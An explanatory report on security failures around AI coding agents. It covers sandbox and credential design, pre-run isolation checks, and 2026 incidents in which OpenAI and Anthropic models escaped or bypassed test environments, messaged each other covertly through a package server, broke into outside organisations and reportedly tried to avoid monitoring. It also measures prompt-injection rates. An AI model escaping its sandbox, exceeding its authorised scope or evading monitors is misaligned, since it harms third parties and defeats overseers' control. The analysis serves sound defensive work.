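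A list of forbidden commands is hard to make complete because an agent can usually write the same command in many ways. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 real command denylists published on GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of them proved fragile, depending on the kind of workaround. Projects that publish such lists may be less careful than a frontier developer, so the rates don't transfer directly. But a longer list would not solve the problem, because whoever writes it still has to think of every wording. It is safer to remove the permission that the command needs.

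The timing of a check also matters. A system may check a file or setting and then act on it a moment later, after the agent has changed it. It may also act before the check has finished. Rashidi describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, since repaired, that could let an untrusted project's code run before the user had accepted a dialog asking whether to trust the project.

Written instructions to the model also fail the test, because only the model enforces them. All four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested also mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. Instructions may well make bad behaviour less common, but a reviewer would ignore them when working out what the agent can reach.

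### Credentials that join separate environments

Suppose 1,000 test runs each have their own virtual machine but all use the same password for a shared storage server. The server can't distinguish one run from another, so it gives them all the same permission to read and change data.

Sharing a password also makes a leak more damaging. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the password. There would then be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak across the 1,000 runs. The first leak would expose everything the shared password opens, whereas a leak of a separate password would expose only one run's access.

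A shared password also slows the response to an attack. Responders can see from the server's log that the password was misused, but not which run misused it. Revoking the password would interrupt all 1,000 runs, which gives them a reason to hesitate. With individual credentials, they could stop one run without interrupting the rest.

The better design gives each run a credential that opens only what the task needs and expires when the run ends. One system in Rashidi's survey also withdraws each permission as soon as the part of the task that required it is complete. Someone has to build and maintain the service that issues these credentials, and work stops if it fails, which helps explain why teams settle for one shared password. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server until July 2026, when the company removed it from new workloads.

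### Testing the isolation before each run

A settings file shows what somebody intended, but the running system may differ. An engineer may open a connection to fix an urgent problem and forget to close it, or a new server may start from an old template. Two companies may each believe the other has blocked internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew their test machines had internet access, and that careful checks of every access path beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner.

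A useful test runs inside the sandbox, where the agent will be. It tries to contact a harmless server that the testers own on the internet, once by name and once by numerical address, because different rules may govern the two. It should try both versions of internet address, IPv4 and IPv6, since a firewall may restrict only one. The test should then contact something that the sandbox is allowed to reach, because otherwise the testers couldn't tell whether the earlier attempts failed because the sandbox was sealed or because the test program was broken.

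If a test before a run shows that a forbidden connection succeeds, the system should automatically prevent the run from starting, because nobody will read a report before each of several thousand runs. The test takes seconds, but it covers only the paths that somebody included, and only at that moment, so long runs need repeated tests.

Even specialists can misread a check. In the sandbox study, arrakis at first appeared to have no system-call filter because the check covered only the monitor's main thread. The monitor's other 32 threads, which did the sensitive work, all had one. This mistake made arrakis look less secure than it was, but the same shortcut would have made it look much more secure than it was if only the main thread had been filtered.

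Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found that its models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In evaluations run with its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. These findings are the company's own, and automated monitors may have missed something, but they suggest that misconfiguration is a more common problem than broken isolation software. AISI reports that advanced models, when told to, can reliably escape from sandboxes that have common misconfigurations.

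Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, because an agent whose intended target is offline will often look for another way to finish, sometimes one that is out of bounds.

### How much a second layer helps

Scale makes rare failures ordinary. After OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its own models could have obtained internet access. Suppose that each run had a single protective layer, and that the layer failed once in every 1,000 runs. This rate and the others below are illustrations, since nobody has published real ones. The expected number of exposed runs would be:

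141,006 × 1/1,000 ≈ 141

Now suppose that each run had a second layer of the same quality, and that the two failed independently. Both would have to fail in the same run, which would happen once in a million runs:

141,006 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.14

With an expected value of 0.14, a review of this size would have about a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one exposed run. Each layer still fails about 141 times, but when one fails, the other almost always works.

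Real layers are seldom so independent. Suppose a single fault disables both layers once in 10,000 runs, perhaps because both take their rules from the same template. The expected number of exposed runs then rises from 0.14 to about 14. Adding a third layer that uses the same template would leave the number at about 14, but moving one layer's rules to a separate source would bring it back towards 0.14.

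Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and daytona's privileged mode is an extreme example. The cause can also be human. An engineer who misunderstands which addresses are internal may make the same error in both the firewall and the proxy. It helps if different people configure the layers, or if one layer blocks everything by default, so that a forgotten rule blocks traffic instead of allowing it.

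Failures also tend to cluster. One wrong setting in an environment used for 5,000 runs may expose all 5,000, while thousands of runs elsewhere are safe. An average failure rate per run would hide this pattern. Agents also differ from random faults because an agent that finds a weakness can use it again and may be able to tell others.

Anthropic found six runs in which a model had gained access to outside organisations, or about one in 23,500. Its sandboxes could have failed much more often than that, because other runs may have had open connections that the model never noticed or had no reason to use.

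### What knowledge of exploitation adds

People who have broken into systems for a living know which flaws are useful to an attacker, and therefore to a determined agent. No one can treat every entry in a list of 3,500 kernel flaws as urgent, so a specialist first removes those in features that the sandbox doesn't have or can't reach. The remaining flaws differ in what they let an attacker do. Causing a crash is inconvenient, but writing to the monitor's memory may lead to control of the host.

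Published severity scores help, but someone has to interpret them. One Cloud Hypervisor flaw in the study scored 7.2 out of 10 in GitHub's advisory database and 9.1 in the official record. The two assessments differed only on whether an attacker needed access to the machine itself or could act over a network. The lower score doesn't make the flaw less serious for a developer whose agents already run code inside the virtual machine, because the developer has already given them that access.

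This kind of judgement also helps a team decide what to fix first. In arrakis's default setup, a reviewer would probably update the engine first, because the old version has a known flaw that could lead to a full escape and the fix already exists. The unneeded virtualisation interface would come next. Hiding the processor's name could wait for months, though a less experienced team might start there because the name shows up clearly in the study's leak test and changing one setting hides it.

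Experienced people also expect flaws that nobody has reported. Firecracker had no published escape flaw until 2026, when two appeared within a few months, and Cloud Hypervisor's first followed in May. libkrun had none at all, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking for flaws because they found no public automated testing or academic study of it. The absence of reports may mean only that few people have looked. People who do look often find flaws. According to Rashidi, one hacking contest in Berlin in 2026 paid for 47 previously unknown flaws across all its categories, and contestants demonstrated flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor.

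Automated testing doesn't remove the need for specialists. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, is a standard way of finding flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced how five recent flaws in Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor were discovered, and found no evidence that fuzzing had caught any of them. The discoveries were credited to an outside auditor, academic researchers and the projects' own engineers. This may understate how much fuzzing finds, because a project can quietly fix a flaw its fuzzer finds before anyone gives it a public number.

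Cloud Hypervisor's most serious flaw was in a component for which the project had already written a fuzzing program. The project's automatic checks confirmed that the program could be built but didn't run it. An outside auditor from Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, found the flaw by hand. Running the fuzzing program might have found it earlier.

Even a good reviewer can't list flaws that nobody has discovered. At most, the reviewer can assume that each component has such a flaw and ask what an agent could do next. An agent that exploited a flaw in a package server might reach the whole internet in one design, but only one machine with no outside connection in another. The reviewer can prefer the second design without knowing what the flaw is.

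Even this method depends on the reviewer understanding the system correctly. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest, and that none deals with mistakes in writing them. A specialist will make fewer such mistakes than a newcomer, but will still make some. A second person should therefore check the rules and the tests before each run, without relying on the rule writer's description of the network.

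## What did the incidents of 2026 show about security skills at the developers?

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time the agents carried on or soon started again. Anthropic's models ran in another company's test environment that had internet access by mistake, and nobody noticed for months. OpenAI's responders could find and investigate suspicious activity but misjudged how serious it was, while Anthropic left a basic check to somebody else. Neither company has published enough about who was on duty, or how busy they were, to show whether a lack of specialists was to blame.

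### Three warnings at OpenAI

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find software flaws and write working attacks on them. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards used in its products. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the break-in. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form.

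The first warning came around 26 May, during training, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the company's package server. The agents had been leaving each other notes there since 12 May. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or explained what it did with this information.

Training continued, and the research model learned partly from runs in which the message board and the forbidden route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. A quicker response in May might therefore have changed how the model behaved in July, as well as closing the route.

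The second warning was an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, the responders linked the scanning to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the server the day before, but OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July.

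OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but one plausible reason is that security evaluations are designed to look like attacks. In an ordinary company, responders usually close an alert once they trace it to an authorised test, and that is usually the right decision. Here the activity did come from an authorised test, but the agents had gone well beyond what anyone had authorised. A responder would have had to know what the evaluation was supposed to involve to recognise this.

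The third warning, which was harder to miss, came late on 4 July, when heavy agent activity disabled the package server. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

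The responders did most of this work competently and quickly, and their repairs closed the routes they knew about. But the agents could still reach the rebuilt server, which could still reach the internet. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within a day of the restart, an agent used a different flaw to get online again.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the message board at that point and did not understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet responders had identified the message board on 27 June, more than a week before the leaders needed that information. Either it didn't reach them or it reached them in a form that made it look unimportant.

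OpenAI's response on 20 July gives an idea of what it could have done on 5 July. The company blocked ExploitGym from running, cut research containers off from the package server, required virtual machines for all of them and, at first, denied all outbound traffic. The staff on duty on 5 July may not have known enough to justify stopping so much research. But they did know that agents had taken over a server meant to help keep them off the internet, which was a good reason to wait longer than two days.

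### How OpenAI found out

Agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July. They were running commands there by the afternoon and continued until 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, later reviewed the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *Zostawili agentom AI swobodę działania*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

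OpenAI didn't notice the break-in as it happened. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server led OpenAI to the answer. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, just over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, including keys to the package server and credentials for a security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had separately investigated the same incident, had already replaced two of the credentials, and had seen the address of OpenAI's server.

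OpenAI then took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 29 July it stopped another copy that it had missed. A company can't stop a model quickly without a complete list of where it is running. Keeping such lists is tedious security work that general engineers tend to neglect.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well it would detect a different one. The company already had two relevant alerts before the break-in, and another would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

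### Unknown flaws and avoidable ones

Even with more training, OpenAI's engineers could not have patched the zero-day vulnerabilities that the agents used to get out, because nobody had reported them. This is a real defence against the charge of incompetence, but only for part of what happened. The agents needed no flaw to build their first message board, because they used a shared credential that OpenAI had issued to them for installing packages. On 19 July, agents took over the machine under the package server by using a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. OpenAI describes this flaw as recent but doesn't say how long a fix had been available. The delay may have been a few days, which would be normal, or much longer.

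The design of the test caused some of the trouble. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some of the benchmark's tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would probably have given the agents much less reason to look for workarounds. Deciding which tasks to include is a researcher's job, but a security specialist who knew that persistent agents would spend days on impossible tasks would have had grounds to ask for a stronger sandbox.

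OpenAI maintains that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time, but some of its employees apparently understood the threat differently. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian report from November 2026 on a Reuters investigation, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's executives and board, and that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. If the sources are right, OpenAI had at least some of the relevant security knowledge, though who had the authority to act on it is a separate question.

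### Anthropic and the open connection

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its cases, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. One model got into a production database. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

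All three were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises ran in the environment of Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. The models had been told that the environment was simulated and offline, but it was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open.

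It is hard to blame only the contractor, Irregular, which ran the environment. Anthropic supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards and has acknowledged relying largely on the environment's configuration as a single layer of defence. Neither company found the open connection, though either could have done so with a short test from inside the sandbox.

The instructions to the models had gaps as well. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, normally agree in writing which machines they may touch. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the disclosure, notes that the prompts did not limit where the models could look. In one case, according to Anthropic, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A written instruction would not have confined the models, but anyone with experience of paid security testing would have expected a list of permitted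 targets and noticed it was missing.

#### A fourth case

Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the company found them in August while collecting material for METR's planned investigation of the incidents. They recorded a fourth break-in, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. By then, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the search had grown to roughly 481 million transcripts. It found no other case as serious.

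The fourth case also began with a faulty test. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally broke its practice target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the environment offered no working way to do so. It then found a third party's machine, took it to be part of the exercise and broke in. In only 1 per cent of the reasoning passages that Anthropic examined, the model considered that the machine might belong to an outsider.

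Anthropic says it is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, because the model had tried to stop. From a security point of view, it may be more worrying. Good intentions won't hold back a model that mistakes a stranger's computer for part of the test, so protection depends entirely on the network settings, which were wrong in this case. Anything that runs unattended also needs a working stop command.

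#### Was Anthropic's own security at fault?

Anthropic states that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" to the incidents it announced on 30 July, because they took place in someone else's environment and the models didn't have to escape from anything. This is true if "internal security" means the protection of Anthropic's own network. But sending a model with reduced safeguards to another company and choosing not to verify where it will run are also security decisions. Anthropic concedes much of this in the same post when it calls the incidents a failure of operational security.

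Anthropic's account of the cause has changed in another way. According to a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic now attributes them both to the open connection and to models that explained away signs that the systems were real or took harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

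Both explanations can be correct, but the first matters more for judging security skills. If the environment had been sealed, the models would have had to break out of it to reach the three organisations, whatever their reasoning.

Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents, under an initial eight-week agreement. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the report covers AI use in the company's research and is separate from the investigation.

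### Cases elsewhere, and OpenAI's autumn

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute had a different origin, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, as some tests require, rather than leaving a connection open by mistake. On 4 August, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without cyber safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The control that mattered was the ability to spot a model going beyond its task and stop it in time. Anthropic now says that when a test of an unreleased model requires the internet, it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt such a run.

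Other developers have had incidents with outside test environments too. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an article by a manager at the security firm Forescout, mentions separate OpenAI cases in which models went beyond the intended limits of third-party environments. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* includes Google among the companies that disclosed similar incidents, but gives no details of what went wrong. These incidents at several developers suggest that the handover between developer and evaluator is a weak point across the industry.

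In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour and updated its framework for reporting them, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes OpenAI agents hijacking a German-language wiki and other sites, an incident that OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters made it public.

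On 24 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI agents had broken into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that were not public. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency responsible for the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. It's not clear when in those 84 days OpenAI learned of the breach, so the delay may have been a failure to detect it or a choice not to report it sooner.

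The 20 September incident is the most informative of the later cases because OpenAI was by then putting its new procedures into practice. A research model in training got past network filters and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic mechanism should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

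The first 18 minutes were a clear improvement on May and June. The next two and a half hours are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing serious activity it could not explain. The staff may have believed that the automatic stop had worked, or may not have known how to end the run themselves. A security team would normally rehearse a shutdown before relying on it. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the incident.

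### Tens of thousands of incidents

The known cases may be a small part of the total. In *Scoop*, an Axios article based on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents include bypassed guardrails, escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitoring.

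This number combines successful and unsuccessful attempts, so it doesn't measure how often security failed. Some of the incidents come from tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The number of runs is also very large. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. A company that runs millions of tests could therefore record tens of thousands of attempts even if its sandboxes stopped every one.

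The figure is more useful as a guide to workload, because someone has to decide which of these incidents involved a real system and whether the owner needs to know. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's disclosures had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports his explanation that staff were working through petabytes of agents' logs and dealing with affected organisations. Software can do the first pass. If, for illustration, it left 1,000 incidents that each needed two days of an investigator's time, the work would take 2,000 working days, or about nine people for a year.

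### Classifying the failures

The table sorts the main failures by five possible causes: missing knowledge, too few people, a poor decision by informed staff, an outside contractor and an unknown flaw. Several failures have more than one.

| Failure | Most likely cause | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response to the signs it saw in late May | Cannot be classified | Which team saw them, and whom it told |
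| OpenAI's advice on 27 June to let the run continue | Poor decision by informed staff | Whether they knew enough about agents to recognise the danger |
| OpenAI's restart of cyber evaluations on 7 July | Poor decision, with missing knowledge among leaders | Who approved it, and whether anyone objected |
| Agents' exit through OpenAI's package server from 8 July | Unknown flaw | Whether a specialist had reviewed a design that depended so heavily on one server |
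| Publicly known kernel flaw on an OpenAI machine, 19 July | Cannot be classified | How long a fix had existed, and whose job it was to install it |
| Open internet connection in Irregular's environment, from January | Outside contractor, with a missing check by Anthropic | What each company had told the other |
| Anthropic's months without noticing the four break-ins | Cannot be classified | Whether it reviewed only a sample of transcripts for lack of staff, tools or concern |
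| Unauthorised actions in the UK institute's test | Informed decision by an outside evaluator | How closely anyone was watching the run |
| Google's incidents | Cannot be classified | Almost everything |
| OpenAI's 84 days before notifying the Australian agency | Cannot be classified | When OpenAI learned of the breach |
| Failed automatic stop at OpenAI, 20 September | Cannot be classified | Why it failed, and what staff did in the next two and a half hours |

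No row in the table lists understaffing as the most likely cause. This is weak evidence that the developers had enough staff, because none of them has published staffing levels for the shifts or teams involved, and readers can't tell from a published timeline whether a responder closed an alert too early because of overwork or carelessness.

The best sign of a shortage comes from Anthropic's training environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing them faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to make the final decision on each one that its automated monitors flagged. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to its models' behaviour in the incidents. These reviewers were probably not security specialists, but they made the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call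 staff on 27 June, who also dismissed a correct warning.

OpenAI's timeline doesn't show whether its responders understood why messages between agents were dangerous, so it is also hard to tell whether they lacked knowledge or made a poor decision.

Outsiders often have even less information. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, has catalogued 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, both inside and outside the AI industry. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24 per cent of them, about 14 incidents, came with a full account of the root cause. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is unusually open by these standards. It came with a timeline to the minute, and the company made its first public statement ten days after agents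 reached Hugging Face's systems. This openness makes OpenAI's mistakes in that case easier to criticise than those of companies that have published less.

### What outside security experts said

Criticism from the security profession was harsh. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg reporters Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that "a lot of people from a cybersecurity perspective will see that as sloppy." He pointed out that security firms routinely handle dangerous software in sandboxes and that people expect them to make sure the sandboxes work. He thought a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulatory action.

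The comparison with a firm that studies computer viruses is fair for Anthropic's cases. Such a firm would check that its laboratory was offline before opening a sample, and Anthropic's models didn't have to defeat any barrier. The comparison fits OpenAI's escape less well, because OpenAI's models could study the sandbox and discover a new flaw in it, which most of the samples such a firm handles cannot do. But Martin's standard does apply to the decision to restart the evaluations two days after finding a compromised server.

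Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, went further and called it negligence, because both companies had broken into several organisations and neither had initially detected this on its own. He was right about the break-ins, but he spoke before OpenAI published its August report, which showed that its staff had detected much of what led up to them. The report makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than Williams suggested, but it also makes the company's judgement look worse.

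Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. How courts would treat such a complaint is still unclear.

The Forescout manager writes in TechRadar that security professionals have faced this problem for decades. For example, a firewall rule blocks one path while a forgotten connection leaves another open, or a user who is forbidden to see some data has permissions that allow it anyway. Agents find such gaps faster and more often. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the breaches should be a "reality check" for developers on how much effort secure systems take. Both men work for companies that sell security, and Morris's is working with a frontier developer, so they have some interest in presenting the problem as one their profession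 can solve. Their description still matches most of the failures in the table.

Some doubt that experience would have been enough. Some of the executives and safety researchers who spoke to Mills had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because a model may get past a guardrail with a technique no human has thought of. Mills also found that AI security researchers agreed simple fixes would avoid some of what made the Hugging Face case look so dangerous. These views are compatible, since cutting the package server off from the internet would have blocked that route whatever flaw the agents found.

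The developers said little at first. Anthropic declined to comment to Gallagher and colleagues, and OpenAI did not immediately respond, although Altman had already said the company might change the pace of its work to improve safety. In its post on the incidents, Anthropic was optimistic that it could avoid similar risks in future. By the end of August, both companies had conceded part of the criticism. Anthropic admitted to a failure of operational security, and OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

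The developers have not accepted that their staff lacked the necessary skills. OpenAI presents the July incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and some people at the company told Mills that they regard it as a one-off. No incident disclosed since then has been as severe, which partly supports that view. But on 20 September a model in training again got past OpenAI's network controls, even though the company by then had new monitoring and two months of warning.

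## How does the quality of security work affect the agents that customers use?

Many customers keep an AI agent's default settings, so a developer's choices about permissions, isolation and updates protect or expose all of them. In 2026, developers made rapid progress against prompt injection, an attack specific to AI models, but researchers kept finding older kinds of flaws in agent products, including some that a routine security review should catch.

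### Who secures what

Coding agents edit and run programs. Browser agents click and type on websites, often in the customer's own accounts, and office agents read mail and documents and act on them. For all three, the developer and the customer divide the security work roughly like this:

| Part of the product | The developer's share | The customer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Setting the defaults | Deciding which files and accounts to connect |
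| Sandbox | Building it and choosing whether it starts switched on | Leaving it on, and limiting any network access they add |
| Updates | Repairing flaws and releasing the repair | Installing it, if the agent runs on their machines |
| Approval prompts | Choosing which actions need approval | Understanding the request before agreeing |
| Hostile content | Training the model and filtering what it reads | Keeping private data away from agents that read strangers' text |

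Even a careful customer can find their share of the security work difficult. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. IBM researchers Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that its permission rules apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which level overrides which. A customer can easily write a rule that permits more than they intended, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because it can't determine their intent. OpenClaw's main session also runs outside a sandbox by default. Pirch and colleagues report more than 100 published flaws in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, 46 of them rated high or critical.

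Default instructions can make a large difference to how an agent behaves. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with deliberately ambiguous office tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of cases without the policy and 7.4 per cent with it. The policy made less difference to the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 6.8 per cent without it and 4.3 per cent with it. Customers of OpenAI's own products get the policy by default, but a company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model may have to write one.

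### How prompt injection works

A prompt injection is text that someone has written to redirect an agent that reads it during a task. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's recent internal messages. If the attack works, the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the user.

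Ordinary software can usually keep commands and data in separate channels. A language model receives both as text and has to tell them apart, so its design doesn't guarantee that it will treat an email only as something to summarise. The danger is greatest when one agent can read strangers' text, see private data and act on the user's behalf. One hostile web page can affect every agent that visits it, so an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

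### The latest measured rates

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a public tracker on 1 December. It also tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates, while the rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent. The choice of model can therefore affect an agent's security more than the precautions a customer takes afterwards.

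Rates from different editions of the test are hard to compare. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, OpenAI reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used an earlier set of 1,130 attacks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent and Opus 5 scored 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's results differ by seven points between the two sets, so Astra's score on one cannot be reliably compared with Opus 5's score on the other.

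Models from one developer can also differ a good deal. On OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent on indirect injection defense (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both scores come from the same test, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

### What 2 per cent in 15 attempts means

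Opus 5's 2.0 per cent is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.02, so *p* = 1 − 0.98^(1/15) ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent

The number of attempts *n* that gives an attacker even odds follows from the unrounded value of *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 515

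Alderson made a similar rough calculation and got about 500, which would be a lot of work for a person typing attacks by hand but very little for a program.

But Anthropic's other figures show that the attempts are not independent. It measured a success rate of 0.2 per cent on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would produce at least one success about 3 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 2 per cent. The difference is much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. Fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success about 38 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0 per cent.

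This is probably because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. The clustering is clearest in a separate test, in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen and an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. An attacker who found that scenario would have even odds of succeeding after about nine attempts. The figure of 515 fairly illustrates how small rates add up, but it doesn't accurately describe either that scenario or the 13 in which every attempt failed.

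When every failure comes from one scenario, a security team should study that scenario, because it can find out what is different about it. If failures were random, a rate of 0.5 per cent would be hard to improve by studying single cases.

### How much depends on the product

A model's rate also depends on the agent's task and safeguards. These are Anthropic's results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on. The attackers adapted their methods to the tests, so the tests are harder than a fixed list of known attacks.

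| Use | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes, which inspect content before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic tested auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

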